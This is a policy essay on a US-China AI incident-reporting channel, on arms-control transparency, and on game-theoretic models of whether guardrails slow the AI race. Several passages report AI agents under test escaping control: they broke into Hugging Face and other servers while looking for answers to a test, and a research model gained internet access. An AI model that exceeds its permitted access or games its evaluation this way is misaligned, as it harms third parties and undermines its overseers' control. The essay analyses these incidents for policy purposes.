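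Speed is the difference that worries people most. Johnson took 70 minutes to answer Kosygin, which was fast for 1967, but an AI agent can do a great deal in that time. Some incidents will be slower, as the Hugging Face break-in was, which lasted for days. In much faster ones, technical staff would have to act before leaders heard about the incident. Washington and Beijing could agree in advance which protective measures staff may take as soon as a warning arrives, such as blocking a list of addresses or disconnecting a hijacked server. The risk reduction centres avoided the need for permission because a treaty set the content of each message. Agreeing on the response as well would require more of both governments, particularly Beijing, where junior officials are least free to act on a message from abroad.

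## What reporting an incident gives away to a rival

A U.S. official who warns Beijing that an American AI agent broke into a power company's network also reveals that the United States has an agent able to do so, that its developer lost control of it, and perhaps which weakness let it escape. Each government would be giving this information to its main competitor, so each has a reason not to report incidents even if it wants the reporting channel to work.

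### Why openness is expensive

Deals to stop arms races are uncommon, even though arms races are expensive, rivals would usually both gain from a deal, and a government that fears cheating could ask to inspect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating usually also see other things, such as how to attack the base they are inspecting.

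In their model, one country might secretly build a weapon while another monitors the first. The monitoring country must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile, which they call the transparency requirement. But it must not learn so much that it would do better by attacking or building up its own forces, which they call the security requirement. A deal can last only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements.

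An example with invented numbers shows how the transparency requirement works. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a country that might cheat, and a finished weapon would be worth 50. Each secret attempt to build one costs 1 and has a one in ten chance of success, so it is worth 4 on average, before counting the possible loss of the deal. The country loses the deal if inspectors catch the attempt or if the weapon appears. For the deal to hold, inspectors must catch about a third of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded. If the chance of success is one in five, an attempt is worth 9 and inspectors must catch seven in eight. The faster a country can build a weapon, the closer the inspections have to be, and the more they reveal about the country being inspected.

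Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security and had hidden the weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusal to let inspectors in as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman rely on research that found no evidence for the common explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

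The talks behind the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had a better outcome. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one missile plant that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the others. The argument over inspections continued after the two governments had settled most other terms, which is good evidence that the trade-off was a real obstacle. Coe and Vaynman claim that it is the main obstacle to arms control everywhere, but that is less clear, since McGuire's point about parity explains some of the same failures.

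An incident report gives away much less than an inspection. The September texts set no limits on AI, so a report doesn't have to prove compliance and can be limited to what the other country needs to protect itself. But Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness, because a rival may infer things that the sender left out. And if Washington says that an attack was an accident and Beijing doubts it, the best proof is the company's logs, which also show how its agents work.

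China would probably give away more than the United States by reporting an incident. Coe and Vaynman expect secretive states to lose more from openness. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a day after connecting it to its own agents, so an official American notice would have given Chinese intelligence little it could not read in the news. A Chinese notice about a similar escape might be the only information that ever came out.

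### Sharing how to test without sharing what was found

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out the problem for AI. A test of whether a model can help with hacking can also be used to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally, which is mostly meant to make them safer, has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. Those designs are especially useful to developers short of chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls.

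Knight and Singer want the governments to discuss safety tests while keeping the results and exact methods private. The two countries could compare how they organise red teams, the testers who try to break a model's safety controls, but not share the tricks that worked. They could discuss how to secure laboratory experiments in which people with varying expertise use AI to attempt harmless substitutes for dangerous procedures, but not how experts get the AI to help. They could discuss filters and usage limits that operate outside a model, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings.

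Sheehan would judge each technique by its effects. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use one that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. But there is no agreed scale for safety, and how much capability a technique adds depends on who receives it. A method that saves computing power might add 2 percent for an American laboratory and much more for a Chinese one. If technical exchanges look too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead.

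RAND suggests starting mostly with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting rather than technical cooperation. The United States could also learn from China on these subjects, since Chinese AI regulations already require some reporting. RAND's main precedent for avoiding technical cooperation is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep safer weapons at higher readiness. RAND worries that better safety techniques could similarly lead Chinese organisations to use AI in riskier places. It accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques themselves, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter.

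*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether cooperation in each area would advance AI generally, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area of cooperation | What a rival might gain | Bucknall and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of verifying claims about AI systems | Details of hardware or data-centre security, or a chance to hide a backdoor in a shared tool | Less difficult |
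| Shared protocols, including incident standards | Little technical knowledge, but a chance to write rules that favour its own companies | Less difficult |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Resources that could also help build stronger models | More difficult |
| Methods for evaluating models | Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and a yardstick for building dangerous abilities | More difficult |

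Their example of a leak from evaluation is the simple prompt "think step by step." It greatly improved models' results on many tasks, so a tester who shared it would also have shared a way to make models more capable.

RAND and Bucknall et al. both put incident reporting among the safer subjects, but they mean the rules, such as what counts as an incident and who should hear about it. Sharing a report about a real failure is riskier, and the risk depends on what the report contains.

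### A sample report, field by field

Suppose again that the agents in the July incident had broken into a Chinese company, and that American officials had sent Beijing a short form on 21 July. The form's entries below are invented, though most follow the known facts.

| Field | Sample entry | Value for safety | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Inside your systems from about 10 to 13 July | Tells the victim which logs to search | Low, unless it says when the developer noticed |
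| Type of system | AI agents under test, not public | Tells defenders what kind of behaviour to look for | Shows what unreleased American models can do |
| Effect | Entered servers, looking for answers to a test | Shows what to check first | High if it names the software flaw they used |
| Containment | Developer is shutting down the tests | Shows whether the danger is over | Low, unless it describes the alarm that worked |
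| Model weights copied? | No sign so far | A yes would justify an urgent search | A yes would tell spies that there is a copy to find |
| Cause | Under investigation | Helps other developers avoid the same failure | Shows how the company tests models and where its controls are weak |

The victim needs the time, effect and containment entries within hours, and they give away little. The cause reveals the most, but it is useful mainly to other developers, who can wait a few weeks, by which time the company should have fixed the weakness. So it makes sense to send the cause later and in general terms, for example that agents reached the internet through a service the developer had wrongly trusted.

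The date of discovery is harder to handle. A spy could learn from it how long agents can operate inside a company before anyone notices. But Beijing would need it to judge whether Washington had warned it promptly, so leaving it out would create suspicion. Washington should probably include it, because it is likely to come out in the United States anyway.

Naming the flaw the agents used would help the victim fix it, but it could also help Chinese hackers break into other companies that run the same software. The usual practice is to tell the software's maker first and publish once a fix exists. Until then, American officials could tell the victim which machines to disconnect without explaining how the agents got in.

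Washington would have more reason to withhold news of a stolen frontier model than of any other incident, even though the IAPS researchers give such a theft as an example of what the channel is for. If a copy of an American model turned up on a server in Shenzhen, a warning would let Beijing either delete it or study it, and American officials could not tell which it had done. If they suspected a Chinese agency of the theft, the warning would also show Beijing that they had noticed. Washington would probably report the loss only if the model was already running and carrying out attacks, when the danger would outweigh the value of secrecy.

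Beijing would also worry that a Chinese report naming the data centre from which an agent had escaped could lead American investigators to banned chips like those that Moonshot AI allegedly used in Thailand. The form should therefore not ask where the system was running unless the victim needs to know.

An incident report form with a list of narrow questions and short answers would give away less than an open-ended description. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant is a good model for the form, because its designers decided in advance which question it would be used to answer.

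### The cryptography findings

In 2026 two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each learned while testing unreleased models that some of the cryptography protecting online data worldwide has mathematical weaknesses. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that they had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

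According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Google had also reported progress, and the private conversations with the government had been going on since the summer. The companies have not broken encryption, but they think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of the companies paused.

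The IAPS definition of an incident would not cover these findings, because no system malfunctioned and nobody misused one. Washington also had strong reasons not to tell Beijing. The NSA protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so a weakness in widely used cryptography is both a danger and an opportunity for it. Allies may have learned more. IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026) reports that British officials told reporters the undisclosed discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published research, which suggests that someone had briefed the officials.

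Companies publish weaknesses that cannot yet hurt anyone. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. This policy is sensible, but it means a voluntary reporting channel would probably include the harmless discoveries and leave out the serious ones.

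Some information got out anyway. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but they did not name the systems. Three days later, the companies said that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. A Chinese cryptographer could conclude that the problem lies in older methods and that an AI model can find it. The second conclusion may be more useful than many technical details, because a laboratory could infer from it that the search is worth the computing power. Coe and Vaynman describe this kind of unintended inference.

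The announcement also gave Chinese defenders the most useful advice, which was to switch to the newer standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of sensitive American networks to find and remove several older methods, including some that many websites use. Anyone in China can do the same without knowing how the attack works. The announcement could help defenders in this way because a replacement already existed. Without one, it would mostly have shown attackers where to look.

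Secrecy probably won't last long. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the three agencies expect criminals and American adversaries to gain these abilities. If the usual lag of about seven months holds, a Chinese laboratory might make a similar discovery in the first half of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the same period, but many organisations will take longer.

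*Chinese cybersecurity expert*, an article in the state-run Global Times, argued that if only a few foreign models can find such flaws, foreigners effectively set the timing of China's defence. It called for stronger Chinese models and security tools. Chen Libo, the security engineer interviewed for the article, thought domestic systems still struggled to find bugs in mature software. Withholding the findings therefore gives China another reason to catch up, although sharing them with Beijing would have helped it catch up more directly.

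Washington would have a better reason to tell Beijing if criminals started using the weakness against banks in both countries. The secret would then have lost most of its value, and both governments would need to know which systems to shut off.

### What a company risks by reporting

The companies' openness with the US government is encouraging, but it may not predict how they would behave after an accident. Finding a flaw in the internet's mathematics makes a model's developer look capable, and the flaw was not the developer's fault, whereas an escaped agent makes its developer look careless. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September both companies were preparing for stock market listings that could set records, and needed to convince investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were safe. Listing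 also gives a company a reason to be honest, because shareholders can sue if they discover that it hid serious problems from them.

A company that reports an incident may also lose a product. VandeHei writes that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several models after reviews that it keeps largely secret. A developer that expects this might describe a failure as narrowly as it honestly can. In the cryptography case, telling the government led to a request to stop the research, although the companies approved of the public warning that followed. They appear to be continuing their tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

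The incident channel could leave American officials knowing less about accidents at home. American companies accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models, so they will not want details of their failures to reach Beijing. If they think whatever they tell CAISI may be passed on, they will tell it less. The government could reduce this problem by publishing the form, so that companies know which entries might go abroad and that the rest will not. Removing the company's name would help only a little, because so few companies build frontier models that Beijing could often guess which one was involved.

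Chinese developers face a different danger. A company that admits its model broke into an American network could end up on a US blacklist, a measure Bessent has already mentioned in connection with distillation. Washington could promise not to base sanctions on an accident that Beijing reports promptly. Congress might object to that concession, but without it Chinese companies have little reason to report accidents.

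### Late and false reports

A late report protects fewer people and is more embarrassing to send. On 26 August OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might have suspected that American intelligence had used the delay to look around its systems. Each extra day strengthens that suspicion, which gives an official who is already late a reason not to report. A rule that the first notice need not explain any delay would make it easier to send, and the later review could examine why it was late.

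False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose that disconnecting a payment network for a day costs $50 million and prevents an attack that would cost $1 billion. Beijing should act on a warning if more than one in 20 is real. If American staff forward so many doubtful alerts that only one in 50 is real, Beijing does better by ignoring them all, including the real one. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that arms control deals become harder to keep as false alarms increase, because a country that complies may be punished anyway. If the sender stated its confidence in each warning, the other side could act only on the stronger ones.

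A government could also send a false warning to make its rival shut down an important system, or offer a software fix that contains a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues warn of backdoors in jointly developed tools, and Chinese companies are already suspicious of American software. Staff on both sides should therefore accept facts they can check, such as dates and network addresses, but never install anything that arrives through the channel.

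A more likely kind of false report is one the government believes. American officials would depend on the developer's account, so if a company wrongly thought it had stopped its agents, Washington would give Beijing false reassurance. Beijing might then think Washington had lied. Each entry should show whether the government has confirmed it or is only repeating what the company said.

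## Do guardrails change the speed of the race? Models and observed cases

An incident channel could carry honest warnings for years without changing how fast either country develops AI. There is little direct evidence on whether guardrails affect the pace, because the US-China channel has not opened and nobody can observe the same race with and without one. Researchers have instead built small mathematical models of races. These show which conditions make a racer cut corners, which helps in assessing whether a given guardrail would change those conditions, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

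### Safety as lead divided by enmity

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number that stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster hits every team.

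Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, its safety level *s* and the enmity *e*. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and that is then its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, the outcome is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it. It therefore stays behind as long as

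(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake with a level of almost 0.4. The follower would prefer this because its expected payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing. Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8.

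McGuire's plan would widen the American lead, and Xiao's plea to stop treating every AI development as rivalry would reduce enmity. In this model the two approaches are equally good, but they may interfere with each other. If chip controls increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and resentment of them raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level would still be 0.4.

A channel that only passes on warnings doesn't change the size of the lead or the hostility between the two sides. The leader would take the same shortcuts, and the race would run at the same speed. The channel could still be worth having, because real accidents vary in severity, while the model treats every disaster as a total loss. It could slow the race only by making the two governments less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, along with sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects,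 which would go much further than the September agreement.

Sharing the prize would reduce enmity more directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model the winner's promise to give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the loser values those causes as highly as its own success, effective enmity halves and the safety level in the example doubles to 0.8. The clause was meant for companies, but two governments could also promise each other a share of the benefits. The September texts provide only for "exchanging views" on benefits.

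### Does it help to know how strong the rival is?

A rival can also learn something about the sender's capability from an incident report. Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and all capabilities are public. They write in their abstract that more information increases the danger, but the results from their formulas are less clear-cut. The table applies the formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.5. A wider range of capabilities means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners, so shortcuts gain a team less.

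| Possible capabilities | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Danger is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take risks. Washington and Beijing cannot return to that condition. They know roughly how good their own models are and have estimates of the other's, so they are somewhere between the last two columns. Learning more about the rival reduces the danger in the first two rows and increases it in the third. When skill matters most, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and weak teams rarely win. If all capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes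 risks when the runner-up is close behind.

The effect of openness also depends on how hostile the teams are. With two teams and an enmity of 1, publishing capabilities never reduces the danger and sometimes increases it. The model therefore supports more openness between moderately hostile rivals when shortcuts matter a lot, and gives a reason for caution otherwise.

The effect of a report also depends on what it reveals about the gap. If Beijing learned from an American notice about an escaped research model that it was further behind than it thought, overtaking would look less realistic and the leader could invest more in safety. American companies would have more reason to hurry if a Chinese notice revealed that the gap was three months instead of seven. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager returned to the subject in 2024 with a model of how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects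 investment in safety.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and never react to each other. Real competitors can slow down, watch what the other does and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Only when the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle is there a risk, which is constant, of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

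Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose safety research moves at half the top speed of development, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The model gives two thresholds for the rate of disaster, a lower one of (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and an upper one of (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by racing whatever the other did. Above 1, racing forever is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slowed.

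Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm would prefer that both keep to the safe pace, but a firm can't achieve this by slowing down alone if its rival keeps racing. This is the best theoretical case for the AI dialogue, because each firm needs no new incentive to slow down, only good reason to expect the other to do the same. But officials would have to discuss the pace of development itself, and nothing in the September texts indicates that they will.

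Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety research moved at three-quarters of the top speed instead of half, the thresholds would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and restraint might become possible at a level of danger where only racing had been possible before. This suggests that sharing safety methods could slow the race in a way that a hotline would not, provided the methods don't speed up development by as much.

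Pacing is harder when rivals can't see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a firm's new model only when the firm releases it, after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can build up a lead during the delay. If the delay is six months and safety research halves the pace of development, the cheater would gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before anyone could respond. When the danger is moderate, firms keep to the slower pace only if the delay is short enough. American companies tend to wait longer than Chinese companies to release their strongest models, so Beijing would have more trouble detecting an American breach than Washington would have detecting a Chinese one.

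As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh propose letting outside evaluators track models inside the companies. An incident channel would provide a little of this tracking, but only when something went wrong.

A better view of the rival doesn't always help, though. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm suspects the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. Both race until disaster when trust is low, while two rational firms almost always stop when it is high. In between, either can happen, and faster detection can at first make things worse. If a firm will quickly learn that its rival has stopped, it risks little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both reason this way, neither stops early. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still. This result is uncomfortable for the dialogue,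 which is most likely to produce modest improvements in transparency, but it depends heavily on stopping being permanent, whereas a country that slowed down could speed up again.

### Does a bigger danger slow the racers?

Two papers from May 2026 disagree about whether the fear of catastrophe restrains rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's choice depends on how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and, above all, how bad the state thinks a loss of control would be.

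An example with invented odds shows why the last of these matters. Suppose two equal countries each win half the time if both pause. A country that races alone wins 80 percent of the time, but 15 percent of its wins end in catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. Pausing is then worth 0.5, and racing is worth 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*), or 0.68 − 0.12 × *C*, which falls below 0.5 once *C* is more than 1.5. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good should therefore pause if its rival does.

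Roussel and colleagues find four situations:

- Both states pause because the danger outweighs any gain.
- Both race because each fears the other's lead more than it fears catastrophe.
- Both would pause if they could be sure that the other would.
- The leader pauses while the follower races to catch up.

They think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because researchers and the public increasingly take the danger seriously. Leaders' beliefs matter most, so an incident channel could have some effect here. A record of near misses, confirmed by both governments, might convince leaders who now think the warnings are exaggerated.

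Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, a catastrophe destroys everyone, including the country that waited, so its size does not affect a country's decision about whether to go first. Only the prize matters, and both countries rush because Tan assumes that the second to arrive gets almost nothing. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings would not slow them, because the prize stays the same. If Tan is right, even a perfect incident channel would have no effect on speed.

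The papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what the rival will do. Roussel and colleagues let both states pause, so pausing can remove the danger. Tan assumes a race already under way in which the rival will go ahead regardless, so waiting does not make a state safer. Tan's assumption fits the mood in Washington better. On the day of the White House Accord, Trump said of the race that "you're probably not going to have a second place," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But the assumption describes what each side believes, and talks could change that if they persuaded each side that the other might wait. Tan also finds that the rush stops if the developer is liable for enough of the damage or if the winner has to share enough of the prize, a remedy that Bova and colleagues also propose.

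### Gan's three laboratories

The most detailed recent estimate is about companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and the leader has the best chance of winning a large commercial prize.

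| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows almost to a stop, and the others respond | 35% (the other two) | About 20 months (the other two) | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

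The gap between 18 and 69 months comes mainly from the prize for winning. Gan's measure of total danger is about 1.39 when everyone goes at full speed. Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces that total by at least 0.0025. For a laboratory in the race, the month must reduce it by 0.083, or 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.083. Another 0.005 comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the chance to beat the others.

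These are scenario values. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from the AI Futures Project's worked example, assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore produced the 69 but not the 18 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, a common rule would lower it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain. Gan also finds that if the full-speed period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce the assumed race.

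The 69-month case also depends on laboratories nearly stopping their research while their stock of chips doubles every six months, and it is hard to imagine any government enforcing that. The 30-month case is more realistic and removes 28 of the 75 percentage points of risk.

Gan's model covers American companies under a rule that binds all of them. It leaves out foreign rivals, and a companion paper deals with restraint between countries. The model's numbers therefore don't apply to the United States and China, but the incentives probably do. Like a company, a country that slows down gives up part of its chance to be first and gets only part of the safety benefit.

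### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Gan also applies the model to the voluntary accord of 29 September. The six executives who signed it were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported.

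The internal controls in the one-page accord are meant to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and after release, and to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later, but until then nobody can enforce them.

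In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each company remains free to decide how much to spend on capability research and gains as much as before from going faster. Making the controls and audits compulsory would not change this.

The accord could still make the race less dangerous. In Gan's model, if every laboratory uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. But the laboratories also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because each month of delay then removes less danger. By Gan's formula, they would finish in about 16 months instead of 18.

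That is a large improvement in safety for a small loss of time, and governments should take it if they can get it. The accord offers less because it sets no minimum for safety research. Gan does not estimate how well the audits would work. The accord also does not require companies to publish the audit results, so it does little about the hidden progress that makes restraint difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

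### What real safety measures have cost

Three cases give some idea of how much time safety measures add in practice. None is an agreement between countries, and nobody knows how fast the companies would have gone without the measures.

The first case is China's compulsory registration and testing, which Sheehan thinks did little to slow innovation. He writes that the early rules were about controlling information online, and that regulators later used the same system for labelling AI-generated content, for companion chatbots and, increasingly, for AI agents. The rules were in force for almost all of the period in which Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, which is consistent with his view.

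Registration can't account for much of that gap, because the Institute for Progress attributes about six and a half months of it to computing power and distillation. These estimates are too rough to rule out a delay of a few weeks. The rules also apply mainly to public services, so they slow the release of a chatbot more than the training of the next model. China's experience is good evidence that a government can require testing without losing its place in the race, but it provides little evidence about rules that would govern work inside the laboratory.

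In the second case, a company stopped its own work. OpenAI explained in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, or about 5 percent of a seven-month lead. The actual delay may have been longer if restarting took time, or shorter if researchers used the days for other work. A company that did this every quarter would lose about six weeks a year. That is a noticeable delay, but an American company could sustain it for several years before Chinese competitors caught up for that reason alone.

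In the third case, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them 19 days later, on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare. A developer that withdraws a model from customers loses sales and feedback, but its researchers may still be able to use the model and train the next one. The withdrawal therefore probably affected frontier development less than it affected Anthropic's business.

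Uncertainty may do more harm. A company that can lose its best product overnight has less to gain from releasing it first, which in Gan's model would weaken competition and slow the race a little. The company also has a reason to keep strong models in-house, where they are harder for outsiders to see. The Center for American Progress wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and a way for Congress to override it. Such clear rules would make restrictions easier to plan for and therefore less disruptive.

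These delays all last days or weeks. If every new model waits 30 days for a government review while its developer trains the next one, each model arrives a month later, but the time between models stays the same. To slow the rate of progress, a measure has to reduce the computing power or research that goes into each model, and so far neither government has deliberately done that to its own companies.

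### Could guardrails speed the race up?

Some critics worry that guardrails make the race worse. If a hotline makes an accident less frightening, leaders may accept more risk. Chinese strategists have long suspected that American hotlines have this effect, and RAND has a similar worry about sharing safety techniques.

Armstrong and colleagues did not examine the question, but a small change to their model shows how it could happen. Suppose a warning system stops one in ten of the disasters that the winner would otherwise cause, and both teams count on it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, cutting corners becomes less dangerous for the follower, so the leader has to lower its own safety level from 0.4 to about 0.29 to stay ahead. The chance of a good outcome falls from 40 to 36 percent. If the system stopped half of all disasters, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2, but the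 chance of a good outcome would rise to 60 percent. In this example, the system improves the chance of a good outcome only if it stops more than one in four disasters.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same weakness. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, restraint is possible at a danger of 0.6. A guardrail that lowered the danger to 0.4 would leave racing as the only stable outcome, and the firms could end up taking more total risk than before.

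Gan's result is more reassuring. When safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories speed up, but this offsets only 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. The results differ because the models rest on different assumptions about what held the racers back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of disaster can keep both firms within safe limits, so reducing the danger can remove that restraint entirely. In Gan's model, the laboratories are already racing, and safer technology makes them race somewhat harder.

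The situation in 2026 looks more like Gan's. Trump has dismissed the warnings, so a hotline would have little fear to reduce in the White House. Companies that already use all the chips and electricity they can get also have little room to speed up. The effect is more plausible for someone like Amodei, who fears a disaster and might accept more risk if the authorities seemed ready to contain one.

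A telephone line is also a weak reason for confidence, since leaders would become bolder only if they believed it could stop a serious disaster. Methods that made models more reliable would be much more convincing, so the worry applies more to sharing safety methods than to telling a rival about precautions. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none, and will hurry. Talks that corrected this assumption could slow the race slightly, even if better safety methods sped it up.

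History doesn't show whether guardrails change the speed of a race, because the American and Soviet navies might have built ships at the same rate without the Incidents at Sea agreement.

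## Could a mutual slowdown be checked, and how long would it hold?

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to cut the computing power or research that goes into each new model without proof that the other is doing the same. Harack, Trager and colleagues (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025) point out that an agreement's political chances can depend on whether its members can check it. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, says they can't. Whether he is right depends largely on what the two governments agree to limit.

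*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. The strictest is the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Inspectors would monitor any cluster with the power of about 16 or more H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Two other proposals would start their ban at 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times higher, which would give inspectors fewer places to check.

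### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre and halt production at any factory that refused. Nobody does this today, and export controls restrict sales but don't track where chips go afterwards. Inspectors would also need access to Huawei's suppliers in China. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how each government would check the other's enforcement at home.

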